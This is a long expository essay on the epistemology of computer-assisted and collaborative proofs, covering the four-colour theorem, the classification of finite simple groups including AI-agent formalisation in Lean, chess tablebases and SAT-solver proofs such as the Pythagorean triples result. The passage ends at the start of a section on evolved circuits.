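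In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience, because anyone who uses the result of a long calculation assumes that whoever did it made no slips. The 800 mistakes that Laurel Appel found show that this assumption can be wrong. If trusting whoever or whatever did a calculation makes knowledge empirical, then the parts of the proof that Appel and Haken did by hand are empirical too, and so is much older mathematics.

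Tyler Burge rejected the conclusion altogether in 1998. A mathematician halfway through a proof can rely on her memory of having proved a lemma yesterday. She does not have to test her memory first, and the lemma rests on yesterday's reasoning rather than on a fact about her brain. Burge thought that one may rely on a computer in the same way, as long as it carries out one's own reasoning and there is no sign of error. Tests of the machine help to show that it does this, but in his view they are not part of the grounds for the theorem.

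Burge's argument depends on Appel and Haken having known what their program was doing. Duede and Davey say that Appel and Haken could in principle have stated at any moment which case the program was on and how far it had got. Duede and Davey describe the task as four-colouring 1,834 graphs. The program actually tested whether configurations were reducible, but the point holds for that task too. Burge contrasts this with a genius much like Simon, whose reasoning nobody else can follow. Such a person's track record may give others good evidence for a theorem, but not the same kind of grounds as their own reasoning. Duede and Davey apply this contrast to opaque AI systems.

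Burge's comparison is more persuasive when the user understands the program than when she simply trusts it. Most mathematicians who cite the theorem have never looked at the program. They accept the theorem on testimony, as they do many theorems with ordinary proofs. Whether their knowledge is called empirical matters less than whether somebody has checked the work independently. Nobody had done this completely for the discharging part.

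### Shorter and formal proofs

Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas started to read Appel and Haken's proof in the 1990s and gave up after a week. They were more worried about the discharging done by hand than about the computer. They spent a year finding their own proof instead. It was published in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) and used the same general plan, with only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Computers checked both the configurations and the discharging. With less done by hand, the proof was easier to trust, and anyone could repeat the check on a home computer in a few hours.

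In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in Rocq. Readers no longer had to trust several special-purpose programs, only the formal statement of the theorem and Rocq's kernel, the small program that checks the proof. Tymoczko's extra premise is still needed, but it is much more modest because it now concerns only the kernel and the machine that runs it. The formal proof therefore makes the theorem more certain without settling the philosophical dispute.

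Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows how hard such work can be to referee. Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Hales announced a proof in 1998, after work with his student Samuel Ferguson. Like Appel and Haken, he reduced an infinite problem to a finite one and used computers for the many cases. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations.

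The journal published the proof, but Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. He started a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof, which he and his collaborators finished in 2014 using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The theorem and the main ideas stayed the same, but accepting the proof no longer depended on how much calculation the referees could check.

### A longer proof with a new idea

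The newest proof of the four-colour theorem uses far more configurations than the old ones. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) wanted a faster way to colour an actual map. Earlier proofs guarantee only one reducible configuration somewhere in a triangulation. A program based on them removes one small patch, colours the rest and puts the patch back, then does the same for the next patch. The number of steps in Robertson and colleagues' method grows with the square of the number of vertices.

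Inoue and colleagues proved that every triangulation contains many places where such a reduction is possible. The number of these places is proportional to n, and they are far enough apart to be handled together, which cuts the number of steps to roughly n log n. The earlier proofs looked for reducible configurations near positive charge, but Inoue and colleagues also found them in flat regions, where every vertex has degree six and the charge is zero. In Popular Science's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough in 174-year-old problem*, team member Carsten Thomassen compares the configurations to handles and says nobody knew a graph had so many. A follow-up paper, *Four-Coloring Planar Graphs in Linear Time* (2026), reduces the time further, to an amount proportional to n.

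For this, the team needed configurations that Kempe's swaps can handle however the ring is coloured. In *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations*, Steinberger (2009) had already proved the theorem using only such configurations, and the team added thousands to his list.

| Proof | Configurations | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 14 |
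| Steinberger | 2,822 (Wilson gives 2,832) | 16 |
| Inoue and colleagues | 8,202 | 18 |

The checks cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, which the programs sort into groups so that a machine with 256 processor cores can finish in a couple of hours. Inoue and colleagues write that "no human needs to look at our configurations", but they expect people to read the mathematical argument and the programs, which they have published. They have no formal proof, which they say would need a proof system with an accepted formal account of the programming language C++. They also asked Google's AI system Gemini to check the work, but do not treat its answer as a guarantee.

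The number of configurations in a proof is a poor measure of how much it explains. The 2026 proof has about thirteen times as many as Robertson and colleagues' proof, yet it revealed something new about triangulations, and the team hopes to use it for maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut.

### No reason short enough to hold in mind

Many mathematicians were disappointed even if they believed the theorem. Thurston thought the controversy was really about the wish to understand. Ian Stewart complained that the proof did not explain why the theorem was true. When he asked why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists, the best answer he could find was "there just is", and the result looked to him like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

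Stewart's complaint is a little too strong. Heesch could look at a configuration and say whether it was reducible, and he was right at least 80% of the time. Appel and Haken had proved by late 1974 that there is an unavoidable set whose members all lack two of the three suspicious features, and they had good reason to expect that most of its members would be reducible. They understood the strategy well enough to explain it and to change the rules when a configuration failed, and others have extended the method. But they still had to test every configuration in the set, because a single irreducible one with no replacement would have left the theorem unproved.

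A proof of this kind is unlikely to shrink to something a person can check by hand. Edward Moore constructed a map that contained no known reducible configuration with a ring of 11 or fewer vertices. The proof therefore needs at least one configuration with a ring of 12 or more, and a ring that size has over 22,000 colourings. Inoue and colleagues note that every correct proof so far has used a computer. Thomassen told Quanta Magazine that he would still like one that does not, and that he will never stop thinking about it.

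Kempe's argument for a vertex of degree four takes a few sentences, and a reader can see all at once why it works. Appel and Haken checked each of their 1,482 configurations with a separate calculation, and nobody has yet found a single reason that covers them all.

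## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof spread over a hundred people

Appel and Haken used a computer because their proof contained more calculation than a person could check. More than a hundred mathematicians proved the classification of finite simple groups mostly by hand, but the proof fills so many papers that nobody has read them all. Many mathematicians in number theory, logic and combinatorics now depend on the theorem, though they could not check its proof themselves.

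### Groups and their building blocks

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo. Writing in Plus magazine, Richard Elwes gives the rotations of a cube as an example. A cube looks the same after 24 different rotations:

- nine about axes through the centres of opposite faces
- six about axes through the midpoints of opposite edges
- eight about axes through opposite corners
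- the rotation through zero degrees, which does nothing

Any two of these in succession amount to another of the 24, and turning the cube back undoes each one.

This group can be split into smaller ones by looking at how each rotation moves the three axes through the faces. Four rotations keep every axis on its own line: doing nothing, and a half-turn about each axis. These four form a smaller group, or subgroup. If we ignore everything about a rotation except how it rearranges the axes, the 24 rotations reduce to the six ways of rearranging three things. So the group of 24 splits into a group of four and a group of six, much as 24 = 4 × 6.

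Only some subgroups allow a split like this. The four rotations about the vertical axis, through 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, also form a subgroup, but if the cube is first tipped onto its side, they become rotations about a horizontal axis. A subgroup is *normal* if tipping the cube in any way, applying an operation from the subgroup and tipping the cube back always amounts to an operation from the same subgroup. A group is *simple* if its only normal subgroups are the whole group and the one containing only the do-nothing operation. The 60 rotations of a dodecahedron form a simple group.

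Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, and always into the same ones, so mathematicians compare simple groups to prime numbers or atoms. The comparison with primes is imperfect because different groups can have the same pieces. The 24 rotations of a cube and the 24 rotations of a regular 24-sided polygon form different groups, but both break down into three groups of two elements and one group of three.

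### The list

Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, gives the full statement of the theorem. Every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group with a prime number of elements, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, which consists of half of the rearrangements of n objects, where n is at least 5 (for n = 5 this is the dodecahedron's group again)
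- a group of Lie type, which in most cases is a group of matrices whose entries come from a finite number system
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of these families

The groups of Lie type make up 16 families, so there are 18 infinite families in all. Émile Mathieu discovered five of the sporadic groups in the 1860s, and the smallest has 7,920 elements. Mathematicians found the other 21 in what Solomon calls a gold rush between 1965 and 1974. They predicted the largest, the Monster, in 1973 and constructed it in 1980. It has about 8 × 10^53 elements.

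The theorem is that these groups exist and that there are no others. In *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015), Solomon contrasts the second claim with the periodic table, since chemists do not try to prove that they have found every element. A new simple group would embarrass the people who say they have proved there are no more.

### Arguing from the smallest missing group

Like Kempe's argument about maps, the proof starts with a smallest counterexample. Suppose the list is incomplete, and let G be the smallest simple group missing from it. Every simple group smaller than G is on the list, so mathematicians know which pieces the subgroups of G can contain. They then try to work out what G itself must be.

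In 1954 Richard Brauer suggested studying the *centraliser* of an *involution*. An involution z is an operation that has no effect when done twice, and its centraliser consists of every operation that gives the same result whether done before z or after it. If the centraliser were the whole group, z and the do-nothing operation would form a normal subgroup, which a simple group with more than two elements can't have. The centraliser is therefore smaller than G and made of pieces on the list.

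For the dodecahedron, z is a half-turn. Its centraliser has four members: z, half-turns about two axes at right angles to z's axis, and doing nothing. The dodecahedron's group is the only simple group that has an involution with this centraliser. Brauer wanted results of this kind for every possible centraliser. Ronan explains in *The Classification of the finite simple groups* that most candidates turned out to be impossible. A possible one usually belonged to a single simple group, which was sometimes new.

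The plan works only if G contains an involution. Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 1963 that it does unless G is cyclic. Their paper is 255 pages long and, according to ETSU's *Finite Simple Groups*, filled an entire issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

About half of the remaining work follows an extended version of Brauer's plan. In these cases, the centraliser of some element of prime order contains a large, nearly simple piece. That piece comes from a group on the list, so mathematicians can go through the list and ask which larger groups could contain each one.

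The other half deals with groups without such a piece, and Solomon divides it into four cases. One is Feit and Thompson's theorem, and another is the quasithin case, where the subgroups one would normally study are too small for the general methods. For each odd prime p, none of these subgroups contains three independent commuting elements of order p. Group theorists expected this case to produce a few families of small matrix groups and a short list of exceptions.

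### Gorenstein's announcement and the quasithin gap

In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan for finishing the classification. Solomon recalls that no other leading group theorist then expected to see it finished that century. By 1976 almost everyone thought the problem was essentially solved, mainly because Michael Aschbacher had dealt with several of the hardest parts so quickly. But from 1976 to 1980 group theorists circulated at least 3,000 pages of unpublished work, more than their colleagues could absorb.

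Gorenstein announced that the proof had been completed in February 1981. Estimates of its length have grown. According to Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, Gorenstein estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 1980, and by 1994 he and his co-authors had raised the estimate to between 10,000 and 15,000. WMI Magazine's *Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2023) gives about 20,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The figures differ partly because it isn't clear which papers belong to the proof.

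The announcement was premature. Geoffrey Mason had nearly finished an 800-page typescript on the quasithin case, but he abandoned it unpublished because he thought a newer method would soon give a better proof. Nobody noticed until 1989 that it left out some small subcases. Aschbacher circulated a repair in 1992, but the combined proof still needed work and remained unpublished. He and Stephen Smith then spent seven years on a new treatment, which they published in 2004 in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages. Aschbacher then wrote that "(for the moment) the classification theorem can be regarded as a theorem".

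He was right to be cautious. Koichiro Harada and Solomon later repaired another omission, which involved a group closely related to one of Mathieu's. Neither repair added a group to the list.

A mistake in the proof could have left a real group out of the classification. Ronan quotes John Conway on how he and David Wales tried to construct the Rudvalis group, a sporadic group. They soon found an argument that it could not exist, got it down to one side of a sheet of paper, and studied it for several days without finding the mistake. Convinced that the group existed, they put the paper aside and constructed it another way. Conway worried that someone in the classification project might have "disproved" another real group without having any reason to doubt the argument.

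### Rewriting the proof before its authors die

In 1982 Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon started to write a new proof that people could read in one place. Even experts found the first-generation papers hard to read, and some of the knowledge behind them was never in print, including techniques that people learned by working together and results that everybody in the field knew. Gorenstein feared that the proof would be lost once the people with this knowledge were gone. Smith repeated the worry in 2015: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget."

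The second-generation proof is a new argument with a different strategy, rather than a collection of the old papers. Gorenstein died in 1992, and his co-authors carried on. WMI Magazine reported nine published volumes out of a planned twelve in January 2023. Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon, in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, continued the fifth and last part of the work later that year. Gernot Stroth is also expected to contribute. The authors first planned on 3,000 to 4,000 pages, but by 2015 Solomon was telling Thomas to expect six or seven thousand. (He joked that one of the project's big contributions was smaller type.)

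The new proof will be easier to follow, but very few people are writing it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who promotes formal proof, complained that the proof available to outsiders still relied on papers that cite other papers that never appeared. Completing the series would answer much of that complaint, but somebody would still have to read several thousand pages closely enough to find the mistakes.

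### Formal proofs of parts of the theorem

Computers can do some of that checking. Georges Gonthier, who had formalised the four-colour theorem, led a team that finished a formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem in Rocq in 2012. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *FormaTheoria* that this took six years and about 150,000 lines of code, about 40,000 of them for the theorem itself and the rest for supporting libraries. The team worked mainly from two books that had already reorganised Feit and Thompson's argument.

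At the start of 2025, very little of this kind existed in Lean. *Classifying the groups of order pq in Lean* (2025) classifies groups whose number of elements is a product of two primes, such as 15. This classification is a standard exercise for advanced undergraduates. The only earlier result of this type in Lean was for groups of four elements.

Nie and colleagues then used AI agents to formalise a large part of the classification in about seven months. An agent starts with a theorem in a book, translates the statement into Lean and looks for a proof. If it needs a result that is not yet in Lean, it formalises that result first. People supplied three sources, and the system found twelve more, which accounted for about two thirds of the pages it consulted.

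The code was more than 994,000 lines long when the agents first completed the proofs. It includes a new formal proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem and continues through the Bender–Suzuki theorem. That theorem identifies the simple groups with a *strongly embedded* subgroup, meaning a smaller subgroup that contains involutions but shares none of them with any of its displaced copies. Most of the classification, including the quasithin case, has yet to be formalized.

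The agents found errors in the published sources, including missing hypotheses and an incorrect divisibility condition, but they also made their own. In one part of the Feit–Thompson proof, 11 of 14 sections failed the project's review at the first attempt even though the code was formally valid, because Lean cannot check whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the one in the book. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their code is much longer than the Rocq version and that working fast does not produce a concise library. So the project gives people better reasons to believe this part of the theorem, but it probably doesn't make the argument easier to understand. It does record exactly which results depend on which others, and no mathematician had a complete record of that for the original papers.

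*A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) addresses the other claim in the theorem, that the listed groups exist. By 18 September 2026, Höhn had constructed eight families and 15 of the sporadic groups in Lean, and proved that they are simple and have the right number of elements. He had not yet constructed the other 11 sporadic groups, which include the Monster.

### Relying on other experts

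WMI Magazine prints a joke about a professor who tells a PhD student not to use any result whose proof she does not understand. The student says her work relies on the classification, and the professor replies, "never mind".

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this kind of reliance can be rational. If Ann has good reason to think Bob has good reason to believe something, she has good reason to believe it too, even if she could not follow his reasons. Hardwig pointed out that experts depend on one another just as laypeople depend on experts. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. He thought that if such results count as knowledge, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

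Group theorists relied on one another even when refereeing. Paul Fong, who reviewed a 260-page paper by Gorenstein and two colleagues, admitted that he had not read or followed all the details. Gorenstein said the same about a paper by John Walter, and added that the referee couldn't follow it either. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell take these examples from the historian Alma Steingart, who found that the community came to judge proofs partly on personal trust and reputation.

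Everyone involved knew that the papers contained mistakes. Group theorists called most of them "local errors", meaning that an expert could correct them with existing methods without changing the result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof *fixable* if all its errors are local. No single person could fix the whole classification, so whether it is fixable depends on the community, and it could stop being fixable as people retire or die. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell also note that nobody has drawn a clear line between local errors and serious ones. This matters in cases like the quasithin gap, which began as some small missing subcases and took 1,200 pages to settle.

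Gorenstein also argued that so many people had worked on simple groups from so many directions that somebody would have come across any missing group. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this kind of belief *coverage-supported*. For example, a person can reasonably believe that no war has broken out because she would have heard about it, if her sources are reliable and enough time has passed.

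This argument is stronger for missing groups than for mistakes in the proof. Anyone who found a new sporadic group would publish it at once, whereas mathematicians often report an error only to the author. The flaw in Mason's typescript went unnoticed for years while group theorists regarded the theorem as proved. But a missing group could also stay hidden if nobody had a reason to look for it. A colleague once asked Thompson to imagine that St Peter would not let him into heaven until he found the one group that the classification had missed. Thompson thought he would have no chance of finding it.

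### Whether the community understands the proof

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell accept that a person can know the theorem is true by relying on experts. Knowing the *proof* is harder, because it requires understanding the shape of the argument and being able to carry it out. They argue that no individual knows the proof in this sense but the community of group theorists does. They do not mean that the community has a mind of its own. They compare its knowledge to NASA's knowledge of how to build a space shuttle, which is divided among people who know how to make the fuel, how to write the software and how the parts fit together.

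Group theorists collectively have many of the abilities that understanding requires. For example, Aschbacher and Smith replaced the proof of the quasithin case without changing the rest of the classification, and other mathematicians have adapted the classification's methods to some kinds of infinite groups.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the community understands anything. On that view, individuals understand their own parts and trust one another about the rest. If Burnyeat is right that telling people things does not pass on understanding, this trust cannot combine what each person understands into an understanding of the whole.

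Adding up people's separate understanding of a proof is not enough to make it collective. If two strangers each understood half of a proof, it would be odd to say that the pair understood it. But group theorists can question one another, trace a fault to a particular paper and work out what else depends on it. None of them could do this alone for the entire proof, so it seems reasonable to call this ability a form of collective understanding, as long as this means only that people can combine what they know.

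Even so, a community can easily mistake trust for understanding. In 1981 nobody had a complete argument for the quasithin case, but group theorists believed that every part of the proof was understood by somebody. From the outside, the quasithin case looked much like the parts that people did understand. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell date the community's knowledge of the proof to 2004, assuming that every contributor still understood their own work. They suggest that one might have to count dead members as part of the community, since some contributors had died by then. It is hard to accept that dead members count towards a community's understanding, because they cannot answer questions or correct an error.

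The division between what the group understands and what its members understand is also not always sharp. Elwes wrote that nobody in the world completely understood the whole proof. Solomon objected in a comment on the Plus article that Thompson, Aschbacher and Lyons understood it at least as well as Gorenstein had, and that he, Smith and probably several others came close. Both can be right, because a few people understand the strategy and how the main parts fit together but rely on many others for their knowledge of the details.

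Mathematicians cannot yet explain well why the sporadic groups exist. The proof eliminates every other possibility and leaves these 26. Höhn hopes that vertex operator algebras, which are algebraic structures first studied in connection with physics, will help explain where the groups come from.

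## Exhaustive search: chess endgames and the Pythagorean triples proof

Group theorists ruled out other simple groups by reasoning about them, and each could explain some of that reasoning. When a problem has finitely many cases, a computer can sometimes check them all with hardly any reasoning about the subject. Programmers have solved many chess endgames this way, and in 2016 three researchers used a more refined search to settle an open question about whole numbers. The programmers and researchers know how their searches work, but they can't say much about why the answers are what they are.

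### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase lists every position that a small set of chess pieces can form, with the result of each if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it by retrograde analysis, which means starting from the final positions and working backwards. For king and queen against king, there are about 40,000 positions once mirror images count as one. The program then does the following:

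1. It marks every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. It marks every position from which White can move to one of those as a win in one move.
3. It looks for positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a win already on the list, and marks them as lost for Black.
4. It marks the positions from which White can reach one of these as longer wins, and repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing new.

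Any position still unmarked is a draw. Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, and Black has a king on c8. If White plays the king to c6, Black's king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7 respectively. The program finds the two mates first and the position with White's king on c5 last.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers build the tables for fewer pieces first. A second program then checks that the result for each position agrees with the results for the positions reachable in one move. Both programs contain the rules of chess but no strategy.

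### Wins of more than 500 moves

The tables contain wins far longer than any that people had found. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in 1991 that takes 262 moves to win. In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found one with seven pieces in which White needs 517 moves just to reach a simpler winning position. The longest seven-piece win, which a Moscow team found in 2012, takes 549 moves to mate. The longest eight-piece win found so far takes 584 moves, though many people had expected one of over 1,000. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points out that such wins are only theoretical, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

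The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé played through some of Stiller's wins. He wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday, and that it was "like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian". Much shorter wins can also be too hard to find. In ChessBase's *A Game That Outlasted the Day*, a player describes drawing a game after 228 moves. He had looked for a forced win without finding one, and learned only from the tables that he had a mate in 39 in the final position.

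A tablebase gives a reason for every move, since each one leads to a shorter win whatever the opponent does. It also shows what would change if a knight stood one square to the left, because that position is in the table too. But a player cannot apply any of this to a position with different pieces, so the table gives her only part of what understanding requires.

Players have learned some things from the tables all the same. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a lone knight can hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress, but the tables show that the bishops generally win. Players also thought that a queen and bishop could only draw against two rooks, which turned out to be wrong and spoiled almost every composed puzzle based on that ending. When each side has a queen and a rook, whoever gives the first check usually wins, which is a rule that people can remember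 and use. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books from tablebase analysis. (Researchers have also tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself.)

Lichess's *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the seven-piece tables took five months to generate. In 2025 Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas added a large set of eight-piece positions, those in which at least one white and one black pawn block each other. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* explains that such a pawn can get free only through a capture, which leads straight into the seven-piece tables. Choosing which positions to search required an understanding of chess. The new tables cover about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but, by Lichess's estimate, about half of those that arise in real games.

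### How a solver proves that something is impossible

For many mathematical problems, a complete list of cases like a tablebase would be far too long. Instead, researchers write the problem as a list of yes-or-no conditions and give it to a SAT solver. This is a program that either finds a way to satisfy all the conditions at once or shows that there is none. ("SAT" is short for satisfiability.)

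A small example shows how it can do this without trying every possibility. Suppose we want to colour the numbers 1 to 5 red or blue so that whenever x + y = z, the three numbers are not all the same colour. Here x and y may be equal. The two colours are interchangeable, so we can assume 1 is red.

- 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2.
- 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4.
- 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4.
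- 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, and it cannot be blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

So the numbers 1 to 4 have a valid colouring, but the numbers 1 to 5 do not. The sum 2 + 3 = 5 gives the solver two conditions, called clauses. At least one of 2, 3 and 5 must be red, and at least one must be blue. Once 2 and 3 are blue, the first clause forces 5 to be red.

Here the colour of 1 forces all the others, but in larger problems the solver has to guess some colours. *The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) uses a version in which x and y must differ, so that the numbers 1 to 8 have a valid colouring but 1 to 9 do not. Suppose 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red, so 6 must be blue, so 7 and 9 must be red. But 2 + 7 = 9, which is a contradiction. The solver adds the clause "1 or 3 is red" and never tries that combination again. It needs only six cases like this one, although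 there are 512 ways to colour nine numbers.

### The Pythagorean triples proof

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether all the positive whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has only one colour. By 2015 Joshua Cooper and Ralph Overstreet had found such a colouring for the numbers up to 7664. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that one exists for the numbers up to 7824 but not for those up to 7825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

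A computer can check their colouring of the numbers up to 7824 in a second. Proving that no valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 7825 was much harder, because there are 2^7825 ways to colour them, a number with 2,356 digits.

Heule and colleagues first made the problem smaller. A number that belongs to only one triple can be coloured last, in whichever colour keeps that triple mixed, so the triple can be ignored. Removing such triples repeatedly left 3,745 numbers. They then fixed the colour of 2520, the number that occurs in the most triples, since swapping the two colours in a valid colouring gives another valid colouring.

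Next they split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers. To choose where to split, a program tried a colour for a number, worked out which other colours that forced, and measured how much this tightened the remaining clauses. It then split each case again, giving billions of smaller ones, and a second solver showed that none of them had a valid colouring. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores.

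People supplied more than the rules, since Heule adjusted the constants in the splitting program by hand, which reduced the estimated time from 300,000 hours. But Dean and Naibo (2024) point out in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* that the solver uses no facts about squares once it has the clauses. They contrast this proof, in which the program did almost everything, with Appel and Haken's, whose strategy came from people. Even a solver's designers cannot tell in advance whether it will succeed on a given problem, and Heule and Kullmann write that this kind of case split "mysteriously avoids an enormous exponential effort".

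Dean and Naibo also note that the method could only have given one answer to Graham's question. If a valid colouring of all the whole numbers existed, the solver would have kept finding longer colourings forever.

### Checking 200 terabytes

A solver may report "impossible" because of a bug. In *Brute trust*, Heule recalls worrying about a technique in one of the best solvers. Its programmer had tested the technique on a million small problems and called it "experimentally correct". Researchers therefore want the solver to write down a proof that a separate program can check.

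The proof is a long list of clauses. To test each one, the checker sets the clause to false and works out which colours this forces. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause must be true, and the checker can use it from then on. Steps such as fixing the colour of 2520 need a different test, because they remove some valid colourings but always leave at least one if any exist. The last clause is empty, so no colouring can satisfy it. A further proof shows that the million cases cover every possibility.

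The whole list takes up almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they split the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues later checked the proof with a program they had proved correct in Rocq.

As with a proof in Lean, people still have to check that the clauses describe the right problem. That is fairly easy here because the program that writes the clauses is 19 lines long, and a person can read it in a few minutes. Nobody could read the proof itself, which Heule and colleagues describe as "a giant heap of random information".

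### Larger proofs and a false conjecture

Larger proofs have followed. The problem above of colouring the numbers 1 to 5 is the two-colour version of a problem Issai Schur studied in the 1910s. Heule's *Schur Number Five* (2017) shows that with five colours, a valid colouring exists up to 160 but not up to 161. The proof takes up more than two petabytes, about ten times as much as the Pythagorean one. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) reports that checking it took about 36 years of processor time.

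A recent result shows why a claim of impossibility needs a proof. In the version where x and y must differ, people had conjectured since the 1950s that five colours are enough up to 196 and no further. In a draft from August 2025, Fred Rowley gave a colouring up to 207. Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026), in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, then gave a SAT solver two hints from his draft: the colours of fourteen small numbers and a repeating pattern between 100 and 120. The solver found a different colouring up to 207 in under two minutes. Either colouring disproves the conjecture, and anyone can confirm it by checking 10,609 pairs of numbers. But nobody has shown that 208 is impossible, and Vicenzi and colleagues' search couldn't have shown it, because it considered only colourings that fit the hints.

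### Why 7825?

Heule and colleagues offer something close to a reason. Once the colour of 2520 is fixed, 2,304 of the numbers have the same colour in every valid colouring up to 7824. In particular, 5180 and 5865 always have one colour, and 625 and 7800 always have the other. But

5180² + 5865² = 625² + 7800² = 7825²

so neither colour is possible for 7825. The number 5 had the same problem in the small example, where it was easy to see how 1 forced the colours of 2, 3 and 4. Here the only known explanation of why 5180 and 5865 must match is the computation. The blog post *how hard really is sat* (2016) lists all seven triples that contain 7825 and finds nothing in them to mark it out as a barrier.

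People who want an explanation may be asking why every colouring must eventually fail, or why it fails at exactly 7825. These questions can have very different answers. Schur gave an ordinary proof that there is a limit for sums with any number of colours, but the exact limit for five colours still depends on a computer. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, about sequences of +1s and −1s, the computer result came first. A SAT solver settled one case by showing that a sequence of 1,161 terms is too long, and Terence Tao then proved the general statement by ordinary means in 2015. His proof does not explain the number 1,161. For Pythagorean triples, nobody has an ordinary proof that there is any limit at all, though one might well be found.

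There may be no short explanation of why the number is exactly 7825, and three well-known arguments seem to support this. Kurt Gödel's work on the length of proofs shows that a short statement can need an enormous proof. In a formal system that can do arithmetic, let G be the statement "G has no proof in this system with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If G were false, it would have a short proof, and the system would prove something false. So if the system is reliable, G is true. The system can prove G by checking and rejecting every shorter candidate proof, but the resulting proof is at least 10^100 symbols long. The argument just given is a short reason to believe G, but it assumes that the system is reliable, which the system cannot prove about itself. Gödel noted in 1936 that a stronger system can make some proofs vastly shorter. A fact with no short proof from one set of axioms may therefore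 still have a short explanation, and Gödel's argument doesn't show that the 7825 result is such a fact.

Gregory Chaitin argued that some mathematical facts are true for no reason simpler than themselves. His best-known example is Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen computer program eventually stops. Axioms that take N bits to write down can determine only about N of its binary digits, so determining many more requires adding roughly as many bits of axioms. This limit is a proven theorem, but it does not apply to 7825, because a program of a few lines could find that number by trying every colouring, though the search would take an absurd amount of time.

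The philosopher Marc Lange counts a mathematical fact as a coincidence if its parts have no common explanation. If one includes the digit before the decimal point, the thirteenth digits of π and e are both 9, and presumably nothing connects them. But he also discusses a pattern that only looks like a coincidence. Take the three digits in any row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad, and write them forwards and then backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen numbers of this kind are multiples of 37. Dividing each of them by 37 proves it without explaining it. The explanation is that the digits always change in equal steps, a, a + d and a + 2d, so that the number is

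111111a + 12210d = 37 × 33 × (91a + 10d)

Lange's account clarifies what it would mean for 7825 to have no explanation. It doesn't show that 7825 has none, because the million cases might have something in common that nobody has noticed.

Heule and Kullmann call a short statement "alien" if it has a proof but only a very long one, and they expect the exact limit of 7825 to be an example. This is a guess with some support, since the triples behave almost like random data and have no symmetry apart from swapping the colours. A long search can also end in a short proof. Dean and Naibo describe how William McCune's program took eight days to settle the Robbins problem, then an open question in algebra, and produced a 13-line derivation.

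Heule and Kullmann report a valid colouring of the numbers up to ten million with three colours, and they think the limit, if there is one, is much higher. They suggest that it may be too large for any computer to establish, in which case people might never learn whether three colours are enough for all whole numbers.

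## Evolved circuits and programs: solutions found by variation and selection

A chess tablebase covers every position that a few pieces can form. When a problem has far too many possibilities to list like this, a computer can instead start with poor guesses and improve them a little at a time, much as evolution does. The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with some candidate solutions, which may be random.
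2. Score each one with an evaluator, which is a test of how well it does the job.
3. Keep the candidates with the best scores (selection).
4. Make altered copies of them (variation), and go back to step 2.

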